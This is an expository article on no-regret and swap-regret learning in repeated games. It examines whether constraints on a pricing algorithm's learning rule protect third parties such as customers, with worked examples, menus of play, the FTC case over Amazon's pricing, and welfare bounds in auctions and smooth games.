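# Whether constraints on an agent's learning rule can protect third parties

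## The learner, its counterpart and the third party

A no-regret learning algorithm is a rule for making a repeated decision. In the long run, it earns about as much as making the best single choice every time would have. Such rules date from the 1950s and are studied in both game theory and online learning, the branch of computer science that deals with sequential decisions. They are a common model of how commercial software behaves. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that sellers on Airbnb, eBay, Amazon and Google Ads use algorithms to make decisions. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, cite evidence that most advertisers on Bing bid roughly as a no-regret learner would.

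The guarantee concerns the algorithm's own earnings. Its decisions usually affect other people too, but the formal condition does not mention them. Whether a condition on how an agent learns can still protect them is a question for game theory, and the answer depends a good deal on the other players.

Suppose an online shop lets a program set the price of one product each day. The program calculates what each possible price would have earned so far and moves towards the prices that would have done well. A rival shop sells the same product, and its manager has worked out how the program adjusts. The manager can therefore choose a price both to make sales today and to influence what the program charges tomorrow. Customers pay the resulting prices, and neither shop takes that cost to them into account.

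A similar case is now before an American court. ABC 17 News' *Amazon algorithm juiced prices, cost US consumers $1 billion* describes an allegation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition regulator, that Amazon discovered in the early 2010s that other retailers reliably matched its price on certain products, even when the price went up. The FTC alleges that Amazon used a tool named Project Nessie to find such products, raised their prices, and kept them high once other sites had followed. The FTC puts the excess profit at more than a billion dollars, according to Fortune (2023). Amazon replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" an old pricing algorithm. Pennsylvania, which joined the FTC's (2023) complaint, claims that Amazon's conduct as a whole made consumers pay "artificially inflated prices". No court has ruled on these claims at trial, and Law360's *Scheduling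 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports a dispute over whether to keep a start date in late March 2027. Price matching is a much cruder rule than the ones below, but the roles of learner, counterpart and third party are the same.

### The repeated game

In the standard model, two players, a learner and an optimizer, play $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks an action $x_t$ from a list of $N$ actions, and the optimizer picks an action $y_t$ from its own list. Both names come from *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019). Either player may use a mixed action, which is a probability distribution over its list, and payoffs are then expected values. The learner's algorithm is a rule that turns the history of play into its next mixed action. The optimizer knows this rule but can't predict the random draws, and it plays to maximize its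 own total payoff.

Each pair of actions $(x,y)$ gives a payoff of $u_L(x,y)$ to the learner, $u_O(x,y)$ to the optimizer and $u_C(x,y)$ to the third party, who takes no action. The literature on learning usually defines only the first two payoffs, which sometimes determine the third. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers with no costs and a buyer who always purchases one unit, so the price the buyer pays equals the sum of the sellers' payoffs, and $u_C = -(u_L + u_O)$. In general, $u_C$ can be any function of the two actions. For instance, a factory's neighbours may care which production method it uses even if its customers and competitors do not.

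### External regret and swap regret

Regret compares what the learner earned with what a simple alternative policy would have earned in the same rounds. For external regret, the alternative is to play one fixed action throughout:

$$R_{\text{ext}} = \max_{i}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(i,y_t)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_L(x_t,y_t).$$

For swap regret, the alternative is a replacement rule $\pi$, which assigns a substitute to each action and applies it wherever the learner played that action:

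$$R_{\text{swap}} = \max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,u_L(\pi(x_t),y_t)-u_L(x_t,y_t)\,\big].$$

Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because a replacement rule may send every action to the same substitute. Both formulas hold the optimizer's actions fixed, so they do not account for how the optimizer would have reacted if the learner had played differently.

The following six-day example shows the difference. The shop can charge 1, 2 or 3 dollars, and the rival charges 1.50, 2.50 or 3.50. One customer comes each day and buys from the cheaper shop. Neither shop has any costs.

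| Day | Rival's price | Shop's price | Shop earns | Price 1 would earn | Price 2 would earn | Price 3 would earn | Customer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
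| Total | | | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 13.50 |

The shop earned 8, and the best fixed price, 2, would also have earned 8, so external regret is zero. Swap regret is calculated separately for each price the shop charged. On the three days when it charged 3, it earned 6, and no other price would have earned more. On the three days when it charged 2, it earned 2, while a price of 1 would have earned 3. Replacing every price of 2 with 1 would have gained one dollar, so swap regret is 1. Neither calculation uses the last column.

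An algorithm has no regret if $R_{\text{ext}}/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the optimizer does, and no swap regret if the same holds for $R_{\text{swap}}/T$. Work on auditing sellers calls swap regret "calibrated regret". Many authors use "internal regret" for a version that replaces only one action at a time, and *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (2023) traces several definitions of that term. Swap regret can be up to $N$ times as large as the one-replacement version, so for a fixed list of actions, either both go to zero when divided by $T$ or neither does.

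### Exponential weights

A simple way to learn is to play whichever action has the highest total payoff so far, as the shop in the table did, with ties on days 1 and 4. But any rule without randomness fails badly against an opponent who knows it. The opponent can predict the learner's next action and set its payoff to 0 and the payoff of every other action to 1. After $T$ rounds, the learner's total payoff is 0. At least one action was played in at most half of the rounds, so playing it every time would have given a total of at least $T/2$. Regret is therefore at least one half per round, however large $T$ is.

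Exponential weights, also known as Hedge or multiplicative weights, avoids the problem by choosing at random, with odds that favour actions with good records. Let $h$ be the largest payoff possible in a round and $\epsilon$ a small positive number, the learning rate. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, play each action with probability equal to its share of the total weight.
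3. After the round, multiply the weight of each action $i$ by $(1+\epsilon)^{u_i/h}$, where $u_i$ is what that action would have earned.

In the shop's case $h = 3$. With $\epsilon = 1$, which is far too large in practice but makes the arithmetic easy, a price's weight doubles for every 3 dollars the price would have earned. After three days the totals for prices 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 6 and 6, so the weights are 2, 4 and 4, and on day 4 the program charges the three prices with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

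If OPT is the total payoff of the best fixed action and $G$ the expected total of the algorithm, then

$$G \;\ge\; (1-\epsilon)\,\text{OPT} \;-\; \frac{h}{\epsilon}\ln N.$$

The proof bounds the sum of all the weights from above and below. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, a textbook chapter by Blum and Mansour, gives the proof for losses, and it works the same way for payoffs. In a round where the algorithm's expected payoff is $g$, the sum grows by a factor of at most $1+\epsilon g/h$, because $(1+\epsilon)^z \le 1+\epsilon z$ for any $z$ between 0 and 1. The sum starts at $N$, so it ends at no more than $N e^{\epsilon G/h}$. It is also at least the final weight of the best action, $(1+\epsilon)^{\text{OPT}/h}$. Taking logarithms of both bounds and using $\ln(1+\epsilon)\ge\epsilon-\epsilon^2$ gives the inequality.

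Since OPT is at most $hT$, setting $\epsilon=\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$ keeps expected regret per round below $2h\sqrt{(\ln N)/T}$. This bound goes to zero slowly. With three prices and payoffs of up to 3 dollars, it falls to ten cents a round after about 4,000 rounds, which takes nearly eleven years for a shop that reprices daily and under three days for one that reprices every minute. Actual regret may be much lower, since the bound covers the worst case, but no algorithm can improve on the square-root rate in general. Blum and Mansour show this with an example in which a fair coin flip decides which of two actions does well each round.

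Exponential weights is also mean-based, a property that matters a great deal when someone is trying to exploit the learner. Braverman and colleagues call a learner mean-based if it almost never plays an action whose past total payoff is clearly behind. More precisely, whenever action $i$ trails some other action by more than $\gamma T$ in total payoff, the learner plays $i$ with probability at most $\gamma$, for some $\gamma$ that goes to zero as $T$ grows. Exponential weights satisfies this because the probability of an action is at most the ratio of its weight to the leader's, and this ratio shrinks exponentially as the gap widens. Braverman and colleagues prove that two other standard algorithms are also mean-based. Follow the Perturbed Leader adds random noise to the totals and then picks the highest, and EXP3 suits a learner who sees only the payoff of the action it took.

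A mean-based learner is therefore easy to predict. Deng and colleagues observe that the $N$ running totals are essentially all an optimizer needs to know, and the optimizer's own actions change those totals. By the end of day 4 in the table, price 2 had a total of 8, built up mostly while the rival was expensive, and price 1 had a total of 4. On days 5 and 6 the rival was cheap and only price 1 would have made a sale, but price 2 still had the highest total. With a long enough history of this kind, a mean-based learner keeps playing the action with the highest total for some time after that action has stopped being profitable.

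### Building a no-swap-regret algorithm

Swap regret looks much harder to control, since there are $N^N$ possible replacement rules. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, found a way to do it with ordinary no-regret algorithms. Their construction runs $N$ copies of one, such as exponential weights, and makes each copy responsible for a single action. Copy $i$ has to ensure that the learner does not regret playing $i$ when it does so. Each round has four steps:

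1. Every copy $i$ recommends a mixed action $q_i$. Stack these as the rows of a matrix $Q$.
2. Find a mixed action $p$ such that $p = pQ$.
3. Play according to $p$.
4. Once the payoffs $u = (u_1,\dots,u_N)$ are known, report to copy $i$ the scaled payoffs $p_i u$.

The $p$ required in the second step always exists, because it is the stationary distribution of a Markov chain with transition matrix $Q$. For example, suppose there are two actions, which copy 1 recommends with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and copy 2 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7. Then $p = (0.75, 0.25)$, since $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.3=0.75$. Drawing an action from $p$ is equivalent to drawing a copy from $p$ and following its recommendation. This equivalence lets the learner attribute each action to the copy with the same number and still follow the copies' recommendations on average.

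The proof takes two lines. If each copy has external regret of at most $R$ on the payoffs reported to it, then for every action $i$ and every substitute $\pi(i)$,

$$\sum_{t} p_i^t\,(q_i^t\cdot u^t)\;\ge\;\sum_{t} p_i^t\,u^t_{\pi(i)}\;-\;R.$$

Summing this inequality over all $i$ makes the left side $\sum_t p^tQ^t u^t$, which equals the learner's actual payoff, $\sum_t p^t\cdot u^t$. The right side becomes the payoff under the replacement rule $\pi$, minus $NR$. This holds for every $\pi$, so swap regret is at most $NR$.

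Because the reports are scaled, each copy has its own record. If the shop had put all its weight each day on the price in the table, copy 2 would have learned only from days 4 to 6. On those days price 1 would have earned 3 and price 2 earned 2, so copy 2 would now lean towards price 1. But the pooled totals, which a mean-based learner relies on, still favour price 2 by 8 to 6.

Learning with this protection takes longer. A more careful analysis by Blum and Mansour reduces total swap regret to order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ for payoffs between 0 and 1, compared with $\sqrt{T\log N}$ for external regret, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (2023) gives a different reduction, TreeSwap, whose guarantee does not depend on the number of actions. The older construction is good enough for a shop with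 a handful of prices.

### Equilibria and the Stackelberg value

Theorists judge where learning leads by comparing its outcome with the equilibria of a single round. A best response is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player is doing. In a Nash equilibrium, each player randomises independently, and every action it uses is a best response to the other player's mix of actions.

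Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria do not require the players' actions to be independent. Both can be defined using a hypothetical mediator who draws a pair of actions from a known joint distribution and privately tells each player its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by doing something else after hearing its recommendation. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

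Hartline uses a variant of rock-paper-scissors that separates all three. The winner gets a payoff of 1 and the loser gets −1, but in a tie each player gets −6.

- The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random. They tie a third of the time and lose 2 per round on average.
- A mediator who draws evenly from the six pairs without a tie produces a correlated equilibrium, in which both players average 0. A player told "paper" knows that the other has rock or scissors with equal chance. Following the advice yields 0 on average, and any other move risks an expensive tie.
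- A mediator who flips a coin between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors) produces a coarse correlated equilibrium only. Both players again average 0, and committing in advance to rock, paper or scissors would yield 0, −3.5 or −2.5. But a player told "paper" can infer that the other has scissors, and would rather switch to rock.

These definitions match the two kinds of regret. If the mediator picks one of the $T$ recorded rounds at random, the condition that no player gains by switching to a fixed action is the same inequality as zero external regret for every player, and the condition that no player gains by replacing a recommendation is the same as zero swap regret. The match requires every player to have low regret. If only the learner does, the optimizer's equilibrium condition may fail.

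The usual benchmark for that one-sided case is the Stackelberg value, which is the most that the optimizer can earn by publicly committing to a mixed action to which the learner then best-responds. In the game above, the optimizer should commit to rock with probability 2/9 and scissors with probability 7/9. The learner then earns 2/9 − 7/9 = −5/9 from paper, the same from rock, and far less from scissors. The definition breaks this tie in the optimizer's favour by having the learner play paper, and a slightly higher probability of rock would make paper strictly best anyway. The optimizer therefore earns 5/9, which is the Stackelberg value and well above the −2 it earns in the Nash equilibrium. Being able to commit never leaves the optimizer worse off than in a Nash equilibrium.

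### What a rule can demand

Someone who wants to regulate the shop's program, or decide whether to trust it, could ask for a property of the algorithm, such as no swap regret. This property covers every sequence of actions an optimizer might choose, including ones nobody has tried yet. Verifying it means reading the code or proving a theorem about the rule.

One could instead calculate the regret in a recorded run. This needs only data, so Hartline favours it for pricing software that firms want to keep secret. However, a good record is weaker evidence. A shop that charged 2 on all six days in the table would have had zero regret of both kinds, but the rule "always charge 2" guarantees nothing. Against a rival who charges 1.50 every day, it would never make a sale, and its regret would be a dollar a day. An advantage of records is that they can be checked for both players. Hartline, Wang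 and Zhang, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025), accept that a rival can steer a seller whose algorithm has no swap regret to high prices, but argue that the rival's own record would then show regret. The rival in the table earned 5.50 and would have earned 9 by charging 1.50 throughout, so its regret was 3.50.

Both of these are process constraints. They compare what the learner did with what else it could have done, and measure the difference in the learner's own payoff. Calibration, a condition on how well an agent's forecasts match the frequency of events, is another process constraint. An outcome guarantee instead sets a payoff level for a particular party, for example that customers pay no more than 2 dollars on average, whatever the rival does. The record in the table does not meet this guarantee, since customers pay 2.25 dollars on average, even though its external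 regret is zero.

A constraint on the learning process can guarantee the learner a minimum payoff. The shop could be sure of earning a dollar a day by always charging 1, since the rival never goes below 1.50. A program with no regret does at least as well in the long run as any fixed price, so it earns at least a dollar a day on average, minus an amount that shrinks to zero. The same argument guarantees customers nothing, because the regret inequality contains $u_L$ and not $u_C$. Any minimum payoff for them has to come from the structure of the game. They have one if they do well enough under every joint distribution of play in the algorithm's menu, the set of long-run distributions that an optimizer can bring about against it.

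## What a regret guarantee constrains

The case against relying on a regret guarantee to protect third parties takes four steps:

1. A regret condition limits which joint distributions of play can occur in the long run.
2. The condition contains the learner's payoffs and nobody else's.
3. The optimizer chooses among the distributions that remain.
4. The third party's payoff therefore depends on what suits the optimizer, and not on the regret condition.

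In some games every step of the argument holds and the third party has no protection, but it has some in games where a premise fails or the parties' interests overlap.

### The Up/Down game

The optimizer plays Up or Down, and the learner plays Left or Right. The optimizer earns 1 from Down and nothing from Up, whatever the learner does. The learner earns 1 by playing Left against Up or Right against Down. The third party loses 10 when the learner plays Right and the optimizer plays Down, and is otherwise unaffected. Each table cell lists the payoffs in the order learner, optimizer, third party.

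| | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −10 |

Suppose the optimizer always plays Up. A no-regret learner soon plays Left nearly every time and earns 1 a round. No fixed action or replacement rule would have earned more, so in the long run it has no regret of either kind. The third party loses nothing. If the optimizer always plays Down, the learner settles on Right and again earns 1 a round with no regret. The third party now loses 10 a round, and the learner would make the same choices if that loss were 10,000.

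The third party is harmed because the learner learns well. Against constant Down, exponential weights with $\epsilon = 0.1$ plays Left with probability $1/(1+1.1^t)$ after $t$ rounds, so it plays Left about 7.5 times in expectation before settling on Right. Over 1,000 rounds, those plays of Left add 7.5 to the learner's regret and reduce the third party's loss by 75, out of a possible 10,000. A learner that always played Left would not harm the third party, but its regret against constant Down would be 1 per round.

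In both cases, the optimizer repeats one action and would do equally well against a fully rational player who knew its plan, so it is not manipulating the learner. Its payoff of 1 a round is both its Stackelberg value and the most it could earn in this game. A no-swap-regret guarantee limits the optimizer to its Stackelberg value, so here the guarantee does not reduce what the optimizer can earn.

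### Menus

Extending the argument to other games requires an exact definition of an algorithm's menu, which Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024) give in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*. Each sequence of actions the optimizer might play over $T$ rounds, together with the algorithm's responses, produces a joint distribution $\varphi$, where $\varphi(i,j)$ is the share of rounds in which the learner plays $i$ and the optimizer plays $j$. The menu for $T$ rounds consists of all such distributions and their mixtures. It includes mixtures because the optimizer can choose its sequence at random before the first round. The algorithm's menu, $\mathcal M(A)$, is the limit of these sets as $T$ grows.

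Two simple learning rules for the Up/Down game illustrate what a menu describes. One learner tosses a fair coin each round to choose between Left and Right, so it earns half a point a round on average whatever the optimizer does. Another alternates between Left and Right. It also plays each action equally often, but the optimizer can time its moves to match, playing Up on every Left round and Down on every Right round, or the reverse. The second learner's average payoff can therefore be anything from 0 to 1, and its menu is larger than the first learner's.

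A distribution $\varphi$ gives every party an average payoff, such as $u_C(\varphi)=\sum_{i,j}\varphi(i,j)\,u_C(i,j)$ for the third party. Regret also depends only on $\varphi$. In this notation, external regret is zero if

$$\sum_{i,j}\varphi(i,j)\,u_L(i,j)\;\ge\;\sum_{i,j}\varphi(i,j)\,u_L(k,j)\quad\text{for every action }k,$$

and swap regret is zero if the same inequality holds separately for each action the learner played:

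$$\sum_{j}\varphi(i,j)\,u_L(i,j)\;\ge\;\sum_{j}\varphi(i,j)\,u_L(k,j)\quad\text{for all }i\text{ and }k.$$

The distributions that satisfy the first condition form the no-regret menu, $\mathcal M_{NR}$, and those that satisfy the second form the no-swap-regret menu, $\mathcal M_{NSR}$. A no-regret algorithm's menu lies inside $\mathcal M_{NR}$, and a no-swap-regret algorithm's menu lies inside $\mathcal M_{NSR}$.

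The no-swap-regret menu equals the set of all mixtures of outcomes in which the optimizer plays some mixed action $y$ and the learner plays a best response to $y$. To see why, take a distribution with no swap regret and group its rounds by the learner's action. In the rounds where the learner played $i$, the optimizer's actions have some average mix $y_i$. If $i$ were not a best response to $y_i$, the learner could gain by replacing $i$ in those rounds, which contradicts no swap regret. So the distribution is a mixture of pairs $(i, y_i)$ in which $i$ is a best response to $y_i$.

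Arunachaleswaran and colleagues use this description to prove that the no-swap-regret menu lies inside the menu of every no-regret algorithm. Suppose an optimizer plays the same mixed action $y$ in every round. If $i$ is the only best response to $y$, a learner that kept playing anything else would build up regret, so in the long run it must play $i$ almost always. The outcome $(i,y)$ is therefore in its menu. If several actions tie as best responses to $y$, the optimizer can shift its mix very slightly so that $i$ alone is best. The resulting outcomes come as close as one likes to $(i,y)$, and a menu contains its own limits. Since menus also contain mixtures, all of $\mathcal M_{NSR}$ must be included. For every no-regret algorithm $A$,

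$$\mathcal M_{NSR}\;\subseteq\;\mathcal M(A)\;\subseteq\;\mathcal M_{NR}.$$

All no-swap-regret algorithms therefore have the same menu. The proof assumes that any action that is ever a best response is the only best response to some mix of the other player's actions.

When the learner has just two actions, the inner and outer sets coincide. Switching to Left throughout changes only the rounds in which the learner played Right, so external and swap regret impose the same inequalities. Every no-regret algorithm therefore has the same menu in the Up/Down game. Left must meet Up at least as often as it meets Down, and Right must meet Down at least as often as it meets Up. The menu is the set of all mixtures of four outcomes:

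| Optimizer | Learner | Learner earns | Optimizer earns | Third party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Up | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Down | Right | 1 | 1 | −10 |
| Half Up, half Down | Left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half Up, half Down | Right | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 |

The learner's lowest payoff in this menu is 0.5, and the third party's is −10. The optimizer's best choice is the second row, which is the worst row for the third party.

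### The third party's guarantee

What an algorithm guarantees the third party is the lowest value of $u_C$ over its menu. Because every no-regret menu contains $\mathcal M_{NSR}$, this guarantee can never exceed

$$\min_{y}\;\min_{i\,\in\,\mathrm{BR}(y)}\;u_C(i,y),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(y)$ is the set of the learner's best responses to $y$. In words, the ceiling is the worst that can happen to the third party when the learner responds perfectly to a constant opponent. It is easy to calculate, with one linear program for each of the learner's actions.

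A stricter regret condition cannot raise this ceiling. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that no algorithm has a menu strictly smaller than $\mathcal M_{NSR}$. A designer can always enlarge a menu, however. The optimizer uses its first few moves to signal which outcome it wants, and both players then follow a fixed schedule that produces it. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner returns to its original algorithm. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) uses no-swap-regret algorithms as this kind of fallback. A designer who insists on no regret can therefore give the optimizer more options but can't remove the harmful ones in $\mathcal M_{NSR}$.

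Moving from no regret to no swap regret can still help a third party when the learner has more than two actions. Suppose a third party loses 10 whenever two players tie at rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues point out that if the players tie in every round, a third of the time each on rock, paper and scissors, the learner has no external regret, because it averages 0 and so would any fixed action. Some no-regret algorithms therefore allow a tie in every round, and the third party loses 10 each time.

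The learner has high swap regret in this outcome, since it would win every round in which it played rock by playing paper instead. With no swap regret, ties can occur in at most two thirds of rounds. The worst case is an optimizer that plays rock with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. Rock and paper then both earn the learner 1/3 on average, so rock is a best response, and it ties two thirds of the time. The third party's guarantee improves from −10 to about −6.7, but only because ties happen to be rounds the learner could have won.

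*Menus*, a survey of this research by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, favours no-swap-regret algorithms for a learner committing to an algorithm against a strategic opponent. That recommendation concerns the learner's own payoff, and following it in the Up/Down game leaves the third party's guarantee at −10.

### How much the condition rules out

The first premise is true but weak. In the long run, a no-swap-regret learner avoids any action that is never a best response. Every other action remains possible, alongside anything the optimizer might do. If an action is the only best response to some mix of the optimizer's actions, it is still the best response after the optimizer adds a small chance of each of its other actions. So if a pair of actions would be ruinous for the third party, a no-swap-regret guarantee limits how often the pair occurs but doesn't exclude it, unless the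 learner's action in that pair is never a best response. A no-external-regret guarantee is weaker still, because it lets the learner play a plainly bad action from time to time if it makes up the loss with good timing in other rounds.

The condition restricts the learner much more when one action is best for it whatever the optimizer does. For example, if electric vans are cheaper for a delivery firm than diesel ones on every route and in all traffic, any no-regret program will end up using electric vans. People who live along the routes will then breathe cleaner air regardless of what the firm's competitors or customers do. At the other extreme, if all the learner's actions always have the same payoff, no choice causes regret and the condition rules out nothing.

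When two actions are equally good for the learner, a rule for breaking the tie can protect a third party. Suppose two suppliers charge the learner the same price but one of them pollutes a river. A learner that always buys from the clean supplier and a learner that always buys from the polluter both have no swap regret. The two learners have different menus, and a tie-breaking rule that favors the clean supplier protects the river at no cost to the learner. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues exclude games like this from the general result because the smallest change in payoffs removes the tie. If the polluter became a cent cheaper, a no-regret learner would switch to it.

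Menus also describe only long-run averages. A single disaster in a million rounds barely affects the average, and its share goes to zero as the run gets longer. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) note in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the average joint play is enough to calculate average payoffs, so the order of events doesn't affect the menu. Averages are enough for a customer who pays a price each day, but they don't show whether a river had occasional spills, from which it can recover, or ten in a row, from which it can't.

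### When interests align

The learner's payoffs may be informative about the third party's. In the simplest case, an investor receives a tenth of whatever the learner earns. In any no-regret menu, the learner's lowest payoff is its minimax value, the most it could secure against an opponent determined to hurt it. That value is 0.5 in the Up/Down game, so the regret condition guarantees the investor, who is outside the game, an average of at least 0.05 a round in the long run.

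Partial alignment can be enough. Linear programming gives an exact test for whether no regret guarantees the third party at least $v$ a round. It does so if and only if there are non-negative numbers $\lambda_k$, one for each of the learner's actions, such that

$$u_C(i,j)\;\ge\;v+\sum_k \lambda_k\,\big[\,u_L(i,j)-u_L(k,j)\,\big]\quad\text{for every pair }(i,j).$$

The bracket is the learner's advantage from playing $i$ instead of $k$. Its average over a run without regret is never negative, so the third party must average at least $v$. The test for no swap regret is the same except that the numbers may also depend on $i$.

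The Up/Down game fails this test for any $v$ above −10. When the learner plays Right against Down, it already earns as much as it can against Down, so no bracket is negative and the right-hand side is at least $v$. More generally, a regret condition can protect a third party only from harms that occur when the learner could have earned more by playing a different action.

Overlap with the optimizer's interests can protect a third party, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Suppose the optimizer in the Up/Down game earned 1 from Up and nothing from Down. It would always play Up, and the third party would lose nothing. This result depends on that optimizer's payoffs, because the learner's algorithm and menu would be unchanged and the menu would still include the outcome in which the third party loses 10 a round. If the third party shares the optimizer's payoffs exactly, it benefits from a learner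 that is easy to manipulate, because a larger menu gives the optimizer more to choose from.

With the original payoffs, a fine can create this kind of overlap. If the optimizer must pay $f$ each time it plays Down and the learner plays Right, always playing Down earns it $1-f$. Playing Up slightly more than half the time keeps the learner on Left and earns the optimizer almost 0.5. Any fine above 0.5 therefore makes the harmless option more profitable, so the fine can be much smaller than the harm it prevents, which is 10 a round. The learner's algorithm does not change, but its payoff falls from 1 to about 0.5.

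### Whether the optimizer really chooses

The third premise assumes an optimizer that knows the learner's algorithm and can work out how to exploit it. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that finding the best plan for a whole run against a given learner can be computationally hard, so an optimizer may settle for less than the best outcome in the menu. This difficulty does little to protect third parties. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer does not need to plan, because a constant mixed action does as well as any other strategy, and in the Up/Down game the most harmful strategy is to play Down every time.

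With several learners, the relevant menu is the one their algorithms produce together. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, give the example of an online marketplace where the sellers are learners and the owner is the optimizer. They prove that the owner may be able to manipulate the sellers as a group even if each seller's algorithm has no swap regret. They also design algorithms that prevent this. In each round, the sellers calculate a Nash equilibrium of a specially constructed game and play their parts. After $T$ rounds, average play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of a mixture of outcomes in which the owner plays some mixed action and the sellers are in equilibrium with one another.

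Collina and colleagues show that no fast method can provide this protection in every game unless a fast method exists for finding Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. The protection also covers only the sellers. The construction uses only their payoffs, so shoppers are exposed to the equilibrium among the sellers that is worst for them, out of those the owner can bring about.

The premise fails if the other player is a second learner instead of an optimizer, because nobody then selects an outcome from a menu. Play has to satisfy both players' regret conditions at once. The third party still loses 10 a round in the Up/Down game, because Down always earns the second learner more than Up, so it learns to play Down and the first learner responds with Right.

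## Welfare when every player avoids regret

In many games, if every player is a learner with no regret, the players' total payoff, which economists call welfare, is guaranteed to be at least a fixed fraction of the best possible total. No other result about regret gives as much protection to people other than the learner, and in some games the total also includes the payoffs of people who take no action.

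### Where play settles

Suppose $n$ players repeat a game. Write $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ for their actions in a round, $x_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except player $i$, and $u_i(x)$ for player $i$'s payoff. As with two players, a record in which nobody has external regret is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and one in which nobody has swap regret is a correlated equilibrium.

In a finite run, no-regret algorithms guarantee only that regret is small. If every player's regret per round is at most $\epsilon$, the distribution of play satisfies the equilibrium inequalities up to an error of $\epsilon$. This error goes to zero as the run gets longer, so any limit of these distributions satisfies the inequalities exactly. Play therefore gets arbitrarily close to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, or to the set of correlated equilibria if the players have no swap regret.

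Play approaches a set of equilibria but need not settle on one of them. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2007) describes a game in which daily play can cycle forever even though no player has swap regret. The regret conditions also do not favour the better equilibria in the set.

*Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives an example that can be pictured as four drivers choosing among six roads, where each driver's delay in minutes equals the number of drivers on the same road. If they all take different roads, each is delayed one minute. Suppose instead that they use only the odd-numbered roads on half the days and only the even-numbered roads on the other half, with two drivers on one road and one on each of the other two. Each driver's delay then averages 1.5 minutes. A driver who always took the same road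 would do no better, because the delay would be one minute on half the days and would average two minutes on the rest.

These drivers do have swap regret. A driver on road 2 can infer that road 3 is empty, and moving one road along every day would cut the delay to one minute. If the three roads are drawn at random from all six, drivers can no longer infer which road is empty, and the pattern is a correlated equilibrium. The average delay is still 1.5 minutes, so removing swap regret does not help the drivers in this game.

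### An auction seller as third party

Removing swap regret can greatly affect someone outside the game, such as the seller in a first-price auction. The bidders are the players, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, and the seller only collects the money. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Nisan, 2016) studies the case of one item whose value to each bidder is common knowledge.

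In one example, the item is worth 1 to Alice and 2 to Bob. Their bids rise and fall together, with both bidding about 1 in 63% of rounds, about 0.9 in 19%, and less in the rest. Bob earns 1.016 on average, compared with 1 if he always bid 1. Alice wins only 4% of rounds and earns 0.038 on average, compared with 0.037 from her best fixed bid. Neither has external regret, yet the seller receives 0.91 on average, which is less than the item is worth to Alice. In the worst auction of this kind, the seller receives only about 26% of the second-highest value.

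If no bidder has swap regret, the seller receives at least the second-highest value. If some winning bids were lower than that, one of the two bidders with the highest values would win at most half of the rounds with the lowest winning bids. That bidder could replace all its low bids with a slightly higher one, win every such round and pay barely more each time. External regret does not capture this gain because it is measured against a single fixed bid, and one at that level would lose the rounds in which bidding is high. By the same reasoning, if two sellers with equal costs compete for a customer who buys from the cheaper one, and neither has swap regret, the price stays close to cost.

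### Smooth games

Outside such special cases, the usual way to bound welfare is to show that a game is smooth. Blum and colleagues discuss a market-sharing game that illustrates this. Ten internet providers each choose one place to serve each month, and providers in the same place split its households equally. A city has 10,000 households and each of nine towns has 1,000. The best outcome puts one provider in each place and connects all 19,000 households. If all ten choose the city, each gets 1,000 households and would get no more in a town, so no provider has regret even though the 9,000 households in the towns have no internet.

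Let $W(x)=\sum_i u_i(x)$ be the total payoff, OPT its highest possible value, and $x^*$ an outcome that achieves it. Roughgarden calls a game $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for every outcome $x$,

$$\sum_i u_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\;\ge\;\lambda\,\text{OPT}-\mu\,W(x).$$

Each term on the left is the payoff one player would get by switching alone to its part in the best outcome. A game is smooth with useful constants if these payoffs are high whenever the current total is low.

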